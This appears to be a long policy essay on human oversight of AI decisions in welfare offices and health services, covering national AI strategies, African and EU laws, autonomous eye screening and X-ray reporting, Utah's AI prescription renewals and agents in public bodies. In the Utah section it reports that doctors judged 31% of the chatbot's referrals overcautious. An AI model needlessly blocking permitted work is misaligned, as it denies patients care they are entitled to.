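Many organisations have not done this groundwork. UKAuthority's *Government needs a plan to achieve potential with AI* reports that 37% of government bodies in the British auditors' survey had deployed AI but only 21% had an AI strategy of their own, so at least 16% were using AI without one. About 70% named a shortage of skills as a barrier to adopting AI. The shortage is probably worse in poorer countries. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* (Shahid, Nisha and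 colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 sources, reports that fewer than 10% of health institutions in low- and middle-income countries offer structured training in AI.

Caseworkers need both time and formal authority to review AI recommendations well. If a strategy leaves out oversight, they are more likely to lack time than authority, because ten minutes per file needs a budget, whereas a one-line instruction from a manager can give them the authority to reject a recommendation.

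Weak review lets errors through, but how much harm this causes in an ordinary office is less certain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of artificial tasks. Including oversight in a strategy would also not prevent every harm. The Robodebt scheme went to cabinet without the government's own legal advice, so a paragraph in an AI strategy is unlikely to have stopped it.

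A strategy has the least influence over who is held accountable for a mistake. Shahid and colleagues found it unclear whether clinicians, developers, institutions or regulators are accountable when an opaque system harms a patient. A strategy can name a lead ministry, but legislatures and courts decide liability.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much benefit could remain after all these steps. Of 10,000 decisions, 376 were still wrong after a 20-second look, compared with 216 after a ten-minute review. If half of the governments that promise better review in a strategy fund it, and half of the funded offices give reviewers the ten minutes, only a quarter of offices avoid the 160 extra errors. On average, the strategies would then prevent 40 errors per 10,000 decisions. These proportions are invented, but any realistic ones would also make the average effect of a strategy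 much smaller than the effect of a good review.

### Older laws may already require a person

Most national AI strategies have no legal force, so leaving oversight out of one does not remove any right to a human decision that a claimant already has under another law. The EU's data protection rules apply in every member state whatever its strategy contains. In 2023 Kenya set requirements for AI systems in its government ICT standards, two years before it published a national AI strategy.

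Several African countries have even older relevant rules in their laws on electronic transactions. Governments passed these laws to give legal force to emails, digital documents and electronic signatures. Botswana's 2014 Act recognises contracts between a person and an automated system. It also attributes an automated message to whoever had the system programmed, unless someone can prove that the system did not execute its programming properly. An organisation covered by the Act therefore could not disown a letter simply because a computer had sent it. This resembles UNESCO's demand that a person or legal entity always be responsible.

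But this kind of responsibility is not oversight. Mozambique's law gives effect to exchanges between automated systems even if no person has checked them or intervened. Most of the region's electronic transactions laws let people correct or withdraw a message, which helps someone who typed the wrong income but does little when the software misreads a correct one. The exception in Botswana's Act could also excuse an organisation when its software malfunctions.

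Data protection laws come closer to what a claimant needs. Zambia's Act restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Rwanda's law expressly includes profiling, such as predicting someone's health or economic situation. South Africa's law on administrative justice entitles people to written reasons when an official decision adversely affects their rights, whether or not software played a part.

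Public auditors can raise the subject too. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* lists human oversight of automated decisions and clear accountability among the NAO's recommended safeguards.

The objection is therefore right that a country may have oversight even if its strategy does not mention it. It is less convincing as a reason to leave oversight out of the strategy. Rules against solely automated decisions may not help if an officer clicks "approve", and they cover only decisions that use personal data. A right to human intervention also requires staff to carry it out. If 1,000 Zambians contested a decision in the same month and each case took half an hour, the office would need 500 hours of staff time, which no data protection law provides.

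### Oversight rules can protect bad software

Green raises a more serious problem. If he is right, a strategy that requires human review could leave people worse off than one that does not mention it.

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the checking the policies require. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot, so the software's flaws remain. Having a reviewer also reassures ministers and the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt software it might otherwise have had to reject. It also makes it easier for the agency to blame its staff afterwards, as Detroit's police chief did.

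Later research supports part of this. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the people were better. This is a problem for governments, because agencies usually buy software that they expect to outperform their staff. The comparison is demanding, though, since a caseworker may decide better with software than without it and still do worse than the software alone.

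Policies can also reward the appearance of oversight. Wilson and colleagues describe how the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Companies therefore had a reason to say there was a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

Green wants to make institutional oversight the main safeguard, rather than simply remove people from decisions. His proposal has two stages. For example, a welfare office that wanted to use fraud software would first have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all. If it planned to rely on caseworkers to catch errors, it would need empirical evidence that they could. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the office could adopt the software only if the justification was approved. This would shift the burden of proof, which now often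 falls on claimants after they lose a payment, to the agency before anyone loses one.

This would have caught some of the failures described earlier, since an agency that tested its reviewers would have noticed that they had no reasons for a flag or no time to open a file. But democratic approval may not protect claimants whom the public dislikes, and evidence is easier to produce for some aims than for others. Researchers can check whether radiologists catch cancers, but people disagree about what a fair distribution of hardship payments looks like, and a report full of figures can hide that disagreement.

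Legal scholars who share Green's doubts have suggested designing oversight the way democracies design public office, on the assumption that officeholders may be incompetent or have bad motives. Democracies guard against such officeholders with elections, courts and a separation of powers. The equivalent for AI would include giving people a way to challenge poor oversight and changing auditors periodically, so that auditors do not go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again.

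These measures can work against each other. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a complicated system fails. Adding a second reviewer, as the EU's AI Act does for face recognition, makes it harder for one careless or corrupt person to cause harm. But two reviewers who disagree have no majority, so the scholars think a third is needed if the aim is to pool their judgement.

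Green's argument rules out a strategy that calls for a human reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer helps. It does not support leaving oversight out, because his own proposal needs money for experiments and a public body able to judge the results. He also attributes part of the problem to lack of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his point that the people who review Google's decisions on Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule". A government can give reviewers more time, but it may be unable to fix a task that people do badly however long they have. In that case, the agency should not count the reviewer as a safeguard.

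### Where there is no clinician to do the review

Some health services use AI because they lack experts. In remote parts of Nigeria, health workers have used an app called Ubenwa to detect birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen in newborn babies. In India, software has helped to diagnose malaria where specialists in microscopy are scarce. Health lawyers in South Africa have argued that requiring a medical expert to review each output is impractical where software is used because experts are unavailable.

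An invented example shows how a strict rule can do harm. Suppose 10,000 people in a district are at risk of a treatable eye disease and 200 have it. The only specialist has time to read 1,200 images a year. If the specialist must read every image, the district can screen only 1,200 people, about 24 of whom have the disease. Suppose instead that software reads all 10,000 images, detects 85% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the people without the disease. It flags 170 people with the disease and 980 without it, and the specialist has time to check all 1,150. The strict rule would leave 146 more people undiagnosed, even if the specialist never made a mistake.

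The lawyers base their alternative on the human right to benefit from science. They would make the state responsible for oversight instead of the individual health worker. The state would certify AI tools before use, regulate them afterwards and offer remedies for harm. In the lawyers' view, patients need both safety and access, so keeping them safe by denying them treatment does not respect their right to health.

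People who build such tools still value individual review. For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers and innovators in 13 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh and Colombia. Participants considered human oversight indispensable, partly because developers often train models on data from patients in rich countries. One described a tool that was 99% accurate but of little use in practice. Another described reviewing the AI's answers every day and reworking some.

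The interviews can't show whether a patient with no doctor should wait for one, because the participants developed or studied AI and the researchers recruited them through a single Canadian funder. But Baka and colleagues also report that many developers, researchers and regulators in these countries lack formal training in AI ethics and governance and rely heavily on foreign experts. This counts against the lawyers' alternative, because a country short of eye specialists may be just as short of people who can certify eye software.

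Foreign certificates are an imperfect substitute. Shahid and colleagues report that over 60% of AI models in low- and middle-income countries rely on unrepresentative data. A certifier in another country could easily miss an error like the one made by Penda's tool in Nairobi, which misjudged normal oxygen levels because of the city's altitude.

In the eye clinic, 30 of the software's 8,850 clear results are wrong. After checking the flagged images, the specialist has time to check 50 more. If the specialist picked these at random from the clear results, the chance of finding none of the 30 errors would be about 84%. The health service would do better to record which patients later lose their sight and check their earlier images. This needs shared records and someone to study them, which a single clinic can rarely pay for but a national strategy could fund.

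A shortage of experts is a sound objection to requiring expert review of every output, but it doesn't justify leaving oversight out of a strategy. If a strategy omits oversight where clinicians are scarce, the supplier or an overworked nurse is left to decide what happens to the patients the software clears.

### Which omissions matter

Leaving the words "human oversight" out of a strategy does little harm by itself. People are less safe when something they need is missing from the strategy and from every other rule and budget.

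| What the strategy leaves out | What can go wrong | When the omission is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The principle itself | Very little directly | Nearly always, if law and practice supply it |
| Money for review time and training | Staff approve outputs they have not checked | Agencies already fund both |
| Conditions for buying software | The supplier need not show staff the reasons for a flag | Procurement rules already require it |
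| A body with the power to stop a system | Warnings from staff lead nowhere | A regulator already has the power |
| Checks on outcomes | Nobody finds the people who were wrongly refused | Auditors already re-examine random files |

Leaving out oversight is most dangerous when a strategy pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly. Suppose four caseworkers have a combined 600 hours a month to review 3,600 refusals, or ten minutes for each. If new software triples the number of refusals and the strategy funds only the software, the time for each review falls to three minutes and 20 seconds, even though no one decided to weaken the review. A country with no AI strategy might have avoided this, because its agencies would have had less encouragement to buy the software.

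### What a comparison of countries would have to measure

The Global Index does not assess whether governance works, so it cannot show whether leaving oversight out of a strategy causes harm. Counting scandals would not show this either, because scandals come to light most easily in open countries, which may also have better strategies.

A useful comparison would look at one type of decision, such as stopping a disability benefit. In each country, independent reviewers would re-examine a random sample of files with full access to the evidence, as the US inspector general did for private Medicare plans. They would do this before and after some of the governments funded better review. If wrongful refusals fell further in the countries that funded it than in the others, the strategy would be a credible cause. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the likelihood and severity of harm, so the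 reviewers should also record how badly each error harmed the claimant.

EU countries would suit such a comparison because they share a data protection law and the AI Act, so differences in those laws could not explain the results. They still differ in wealth and in how well their agencies work. After December 2027, when the Act's oversight duties for public benefits begin in all these countries, it will be harder to tell what a national strategy adds.

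The comparison would have to be large. In the earlier example, promising better review in a strategy reduced errors from 376 to 336 per 10,000 decisions on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to re-examine about 34,000 decisions in each group of countries. They would need only about 1,800 in each group if they compared offices that actually gave reviewers ten minutes with offices that did not. Both figures assume that decisions are independent, so a real study would need more decisions. It would also need many countries, because with only two, another reform in one of them could explain the result. Researchers should record whether the money arrived and how long reviewers spent on each file, so that if errors did not fall, they could tell whether the strategy had not changed the review or the longer review had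 not helped.

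## When may an AI system act without a human deciding each case?

If longer reviews fail to reduce errors, an agency has to consider whether its software would do better without a reviewer. A few health services let software act alone on narrow tasks, and public bodies have begun to use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. Supporters usually defend these arrangements by citing accuracy or access. Some objections would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

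### The accuracy argument

The strongest argument for letting an AI system act without case-by-case review is that reviewers can harm patients by adding more errors than they remove, as in the earlier worked example. If a hospital knows this about its own reviewers and still requires their approval, it accepts more wrong diagnoses and longer waits for results.

The usual evidence that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The average shortfall was small, about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision tasks such as diagnosis, and combinations did better at creating content such as text. People with AI also clearly outperformed people without it, so the result does not support taking AI away from doctors.

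Those experiments are out of date because they used much weaker models. In a 2025 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians worked with a chatbot that formed its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's and listed the disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave it second, and 75% with conventional resources. The chatbot alone scored 90%, but the difference between this and either score for clinicians working with it was not statistically significant. A well-designed collaboration may therefore lose little accuracy compared with the chatbot alone, though there was no sign in the trial that clinicians improved on it.

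Newer systems have widened the gap between software and unaided doctors. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports a peer-reviewed study in which Microsoft's system was more accurate than generalist physicians in simulated cases and chose tests with a lower estimated cost. In the version of the study that Microsoft released in June 2025, the system solved about 80% of a set of difficult published cases and the physicians about 20%, but the physicians worked without colleagues, reference books or AI. No group of doctors reviewed the system's answers, so the study cannot show whether review would have helped or harmed. Hospitals need a comparison of the system with and without doctors' review, but such comparisons are still rare for the latest models.

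Counting errors can also mislead. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and ten are dangerous and 90 trivial. A reviewer corrects 20 trivial errors and eight dangerous ones, which look absurd to a doctor, but introduces 60 new trivial errors. The total rises to 132, but only two dangerous errors remain. If a dangerous error does as much harm as 20 trivial ones, review has cut the harm from 290 units to 170. The accuracy argument holds only if reviewers fail to reduce serious harm, and a hospital can't tell whether they do from an overall accuracy score.

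### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices, and treatment works best early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it excludes people with persistent vision loss or previous laser treatment. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result and the patient needs an ordinary examination. It does not check for other eye diseases.

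The FDA relied on a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The researchers had decided in advance that the software had to detect at least 85% of the people with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. About one in eight people with more than mild disease would still have received a reassuring result, which is a reason to repeat the test every year.

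Responsibility is unusually clear. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it, and the maker of IDx-DR has done so. A clinic that photographs a patient outside the group for which the system is authorised takes on the risk itself.

The clearest benefit since launch has been better access to eye examinations. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), all the young people with diabetes who were offered the AI test on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Uptake has been slow, however. Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of test up to mid-2023, although some 38 million Americans have diabetes.

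### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal. All other images go to a radiologist. Hospitals first run it on old images, then let it draft reports under supervision, and only then allow it to issue reports alone.

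Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial system for automatically reporting normal X-rays, using images from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%), while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72%. It recognised only 120 of the 429 normal images, so a hospital using it would have automated about 8% of its reports.

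The 99.1% figure makes the system's normal reports sound safer than they are. The software would have called 130 images normal, but ten of them, about one in 13, were abnormal, though only one was critical. In Finnish primary care, where more patients are healthy, Keski-Filppula and colleagues found nine such errors, all involving minor findings, among about 1,700 normal reports. This kind of software can therefore be reasonable in a health centre but a poor choice in a hospital, where it saves little reading time and a larger share of its normal reports are wrong.

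Liability is less clear than for the American eye test. In the EU, the manufacturer is liable for a defective product, and a revised directive that expressly covers software applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a patient may find it hard to prove that one missed shadow makes a product defective, because the manufacturer never promised that it would find every one. The hospital may also be at fault if it used the product on an unsuitable group of patients.

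### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed a contract in October 2025 that sets out how an AI system renews prescriptions (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the system checks a national database of dispensed medicines for a more recent prescription. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It must pass the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or a possible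 complication, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from AI and can refer it back.

In Doctronic's Utah pilot of AI prescription renewals, human review shrinks in three phases. Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and then only 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. This matters because that phase is the first in which patients take the drugs before a doctor has reviewed the decision.

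No large trial preceded the launch. Doctronic offered a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a drug, and physician Eric Bressman told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first. The contract lists what the company must measure, such as agreement with doctors, but sets no pass mark. The researchers who tested the eye software had committed to one.

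#### What the first months showed

In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. For every 100 requests, doctors agreed with about 66 renewals, wanted more information about six and thought about nine referrals were overcautious.

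A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This measure is generous because only disagreements went to a second doctor, whose opinion could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing if the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom. The state has since started an independent review.

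About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Neither finding is surprising so early. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous and each patient had one renewal, the chance of seeing no dangerous case would be 61% among the first 250 patients and still 8% among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases.

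Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor was approving every renewal. The contract lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year. Utah has approved a second company, Legion, to renew prescriptions for maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

#### Is a renewal a medical decision?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live, and in April asked the state to suspend it. It argued that every renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, because side effects, other drugs or a new illness can make an old prescription unsafe. The American College of Physicians (ACP) added that a doctor may discover that a patient is getting worse when the patient asks for more tablets.

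The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the state's fuller answer, comparing the chatbot with the care patients actually get, in which busy clinicians approve refills from a queue and pharmacists may give an emergency supply using only their own records. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Some studies associate about 125,000 American deaths a year with people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

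This comparison is fair, but the memorandum also shows its limits. A pharmacist's emergency supply is a stopgap, while the chatbot handles long-term treatment, where the office accepts that missing health records matter most. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on that list. It recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and Perrone reports that a drug of this type has since been removed. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposes questions about bleeding, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year. The board's criticism therefore led to better limits, though the state could have had the advice before launch. Companies now present proposals to a working group of the board, under the procedure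 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The contract preserves an injured patient's legal remedies, but it stops the licensing authority from disciplining a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it makes the company's liability more important. Doctronic's public terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and no longer applying the cap to renewals. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about who is responsible for prescribing errors.

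Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor changes a system after approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, and the company hopes to add more drugs. Fewer unnecessary referrals would help patients, but the retuned system would differ somewhat from the one the doctors reviewed. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) adds that reports of individual incidents are poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline in performance, which might occur in an updated system.

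### AI agents in public bodies

The eye test and the chest X-ray each produce one result, which a person could in principle approve. An AI agent may read a letter, search three databases, update a record and send a reply. By the time it drafts a decision, it has made many smaller choices about what to look up and what to ignore.

The best-documented AI agents in government do fairly modest work. In September 2025 Ukraine added an agent to Diia, its app for public services, that answers questions and can issue an income certificate at a citizen's request. In December 2025 the FDA gave its staff optional agents for tasks such as managing meetings and assisting with reviews and inspections, with human oversight as a stated condition. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK, its public services website. None of these announcements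 described an agent that would deny someone a benefit on its own.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent performs ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 10% of cases will contain an error. Having a person approve every step would take 10,000 approvals for 1,000 cases, and few people could read them all carefully. But an official who sees only the final letter may mistake a wrong address from step two for an established fact.

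*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action, and places controls at the moment of action. In a housing benefit office, an agent could search records and draft letters freely, but would not have technical permission to stop a payment until an official approved it. The official would need to see which records the agent had used. The legal requirement for a human decision would then apply to a specific step, even though the agent's work has no natural pause.

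Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, to require human approval at significant checkpoints such as irreversible actions, and to check that the approval remains effective. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to identify its own checkpoints. This is difficult because actions that look trivial can have serious consequences. For example, if an agent changes a claimant's address incorrectly, a letter containing a deadline could go to the wrong house.

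### Reasons to keep a human decision even when software is more accurate

A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, but someone about to lose a benefit also has a claim to be treated properly, and more accurate decisions do not automatically satisfy that claim.

The oldest such claim is the right to be heard. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a hearing before EU bodies take a measure that would adversely affect them, and many national laws have similar rules. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a person without other income might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. A chatbot can record what a claimant writes, but the claimant is heard only if what they write can change the result. Software that only weighs fixed factors doesn't meet that condition.

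Officials need discretion because rules can't anticipate every case. English courts have long held that an authority with discretion may have a policy but must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because she was identifying her brother's body. An official can see that this is a good excuse even if no list includes it. A language model might well identify it as one too, and might be more consistent than officials who excuse only the people they like. The harder problem is whether a model should have the authority to make exceptions, since this means deciding what the public should forgive, and voters can hold a minister to account for that decision.

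Answerability means that someone can be asked for reasons, admit a mistake and suffer consequences. This does not strictly require a person to decide each case. A named manager can answer for a system, as UNESCO's text allows, if they know enough to explain its results. Dignity is a stronger but vaguer reason for a human decision. On this view, a person who will lose their home deserves to have someone understand what that means before it happens. An official who approves the eviction in two seconds does not understand it either, so the argument supports a real human decision but not a nominal review.

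The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for such a right is weak and that people would gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Human officials can be biased, tired and hard to question. Huq's argument is strong where people would otherwise wait a long time for an official to read their case carelessly. It is weaker for refusals and penalties, where the person needs someone with the power to make an exception.

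Surveys suggest that people disagree about relying on AI. In a study published in 2020, Araujo and colleagues asked 958 Dutch adults about decisions in health, justice and the media. For some serious decisions, participants rated AI as highly as human experts or higher. In a December 2022 Pew survey of Americans, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment, yet more people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes (40%) than to increase them (27%). Both surveys are old, and imagining a machine decision differs from receiving one. Doctronic says many of its patients in Utah return for second and third prescriptions, which suggests that they value speed, but this group excludes patients who disliked the service and did not return.

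Experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) may explain part of the disagreement. Participants considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI offered a hearing and gave reasons they could understand. Part of what people want from a human decision may therefore be a fair procedure, and software can provide some of that. However, a procedure that feels fair may not be fair, since a polite chatbot could make people feel heard even if nothing they said affected the decision.

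### Four tests for delegation

Delegation within set limits can satisfy UNESCO's general clause on ceding control, because people choose the limits and keep responsibility. It fits the stricter paragraph on health much less well. Software that tells a diabetic patient to come back in a year has made a diagnostic decision that no clinician confirmed. Utah could argue that the original doctor chose the treatment and the chatbot only continues it. But if the licensing board is right that each renewal is a new clinical judgement, the last two phases breach the paragraph. Applying the paragraph literally would also have left many of the young people in the ACCESS trial without an examination. Four tests would serve patients and claimants better than a ban on delegation.

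An organisation needs more evidence when the system's errors would be more severe or harder to reverse. An error is reversible in practice only if someone will notice it in time. A missed eye disease, for example, is partly reversible if the patient returns the following year, but not if they never return. The organisation should measure the software's accuracy without human review, on the people who will actually use it, and compare the results with those of the software under human review and of the service those people would otherwise get. Access to a person means being able to reach someone who can change the result, and to do so before the harm occurs if the decision goes against the individual.

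| Delegated task | Severity and reversibility | Accuracy when working alone | Access to a person | Reasonable to delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Serious, but a yearly test gives a second chance | Passed fixed targets in a trial | Specialist for positive or unclear results | Yes, within the authorised group |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays | Occasionally grave, and easy to overlook | Strong, but depends on the mix of patients | The treating doctor can ask for a second reading | Yes, after a local test |
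| Renewing a low-risk drug in Utah | Usually mild and correctable | Early agreement figures from the company's doctors | Doctor on request, and a pharmacist | Not until independent results are in |
| Renewing a blood thinner in Utah | Can be fatal | Too few cases to measure rare harm | The same, with visits proposed | No |
| Issuing an income certificate | Minor, and the office can reissue it | Easy to check against tax records | Needs a staffed helpline | Yes |
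| Stopping housing benefit | May cost someone their home | Accuracy alone does not settle it | Must come before the payment stops | No |

The two Utah drugs have different answers in the table, even though the same chatbot handles both, because a regulator can delegate one part of a service without delegating another. The answer for low-risk drugs could change within months if the independent review finds few serious errors. Better software would not change the answer for housing benefit, but the agency could still automate awards if an official hears from the claimant before any refusal.

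## How can oversight be designed and tested?

If an official must decide whether to stop someone's housing benefit after an AI recommends it, the agency needs to know how often that official would notice a wrong recommendation. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or, failing that, to state openly as an assumption. It reports the burden on reviewers and the running cost alongside reliability. The same approach suits welfare offices and hospitals, where most safeguards take staff time and managers have to choose between them.

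### Designing the reviewer's work

Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's can weaken automation bias. A caseworker would read the payslips, record "continue" or "stop", and only then open the recommendation. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests this for non-urgent work. The record also shows how often the software changes the caseworker's mind.

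When caseworkers must decide before seeing the software's recommendation, they do the whole job themselves and the software saves no time. The evidence that this order improves decisions is also mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did no better when the chatbot gave its opinion second than when it gave it first. An agency could limit the extra work by hiding the recommendation in only a random tenth of cases, which would also keep caseworkers in practice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends periodic tests of how staff decide without the system.

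Caseload limits address the most obvious cause of review in name only. The checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. If a caseworker reviews for five and a half hours a day and each file takes ten minutes, the limit is 33 files. The agency also has to decide what happens to the 34th. If the software may act on it alone, the limit protects only the caseworker, so the claimant's payment should continue until someone is free to review the file.

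Caseload limits cost money because they require more staff or longer queues. The evidence for them comes mainly from failures, such as Cigna's reported 1.2-second denials, and from aviation research, cited by the EDPS, on how time pressure worsens automation bias. An agency cannot determine from this evidence how many files are too many.

Extra time helps only if reviewers spend it on the right files. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started to regrade every answer but found this inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to focus on borderline marks, unusual answers and cases where the AI was least confident. Some also liked to pick the easiest or most fun answers to check, which is a poor way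 to find errors.

The screens designed in the workshops had filters, reminders to take breaks and, in one case, a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, so that users would not feel they had to redo every grade. Leaving out the accept button suits someone who monitors many low-stakes outputs, but it would be dangerous for benefit refusals, because doing nothing would count as approval. Better screens are cheap compared with more staff, but the workshops did not measure whether the designs helped anyone catch more errors.

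A reviewer who sees only "high risk" has nothing specific to check, as the Dutch officials found. Designers can fix this by showing the reasons for an output and how uncertain it is. For a housing claimant, the screen might show that payroll records list two employers in March and that the software has not compared the dates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing a range instead of a single score. The agency may have to pay the supplier for these features, or choose a simpler model that staff can follow.

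Explanations can also mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Other research the EDPS cites found that simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard. An agency should therefore test whether an explanation helps staff tell right outputs from wrong ones, rather than rely on whether they like it.

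*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also proposes that reviewers record a reason whether they agree or disagree with a recommendation. This removes the incentive that the Home Office's IPIC software gave officials to accept recommendations. Recording reasons takes time in every case, and staff may start pasting in a stock phrase, so someone has to read a sample of the reasons.

### Giving people the power to object

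According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited clerks from changing the category the software assigned, because the managers feared scrutiny from above. In its checklist, the EDPS therefore asks organisations to write the power to override into job descriptions and to give staff "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a staff member pause the entire system over a suspected systemic fault without fear of reprisal. Colleen Taylor warned managers about Robodebt but had no authority to pause it.

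A pause creates a backlog, and some pauses will prove unnecessary. Payments should continue during a pause so that claimants do not lose income. The evidence again comes from cases rather than trials. In one case, the exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades in 2020 with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

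A second reviewer protects against one person's lapse or prejudice. The second person can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer. The latter makes their decisions more independent, but the agency needs a rule for disagreements. For a benefit, the simplest rule is to continue payment unless both reviewers agree to stop it.

The gain from adding a second reviewer depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 60 errors in 100. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84. But suppose 25 of the errors cannot be detected from the file, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other 75. Each still catches 60, but together they catch only 72. In that case, the agency would gain more by adding the missing information to the file than by adding a second reviewer.

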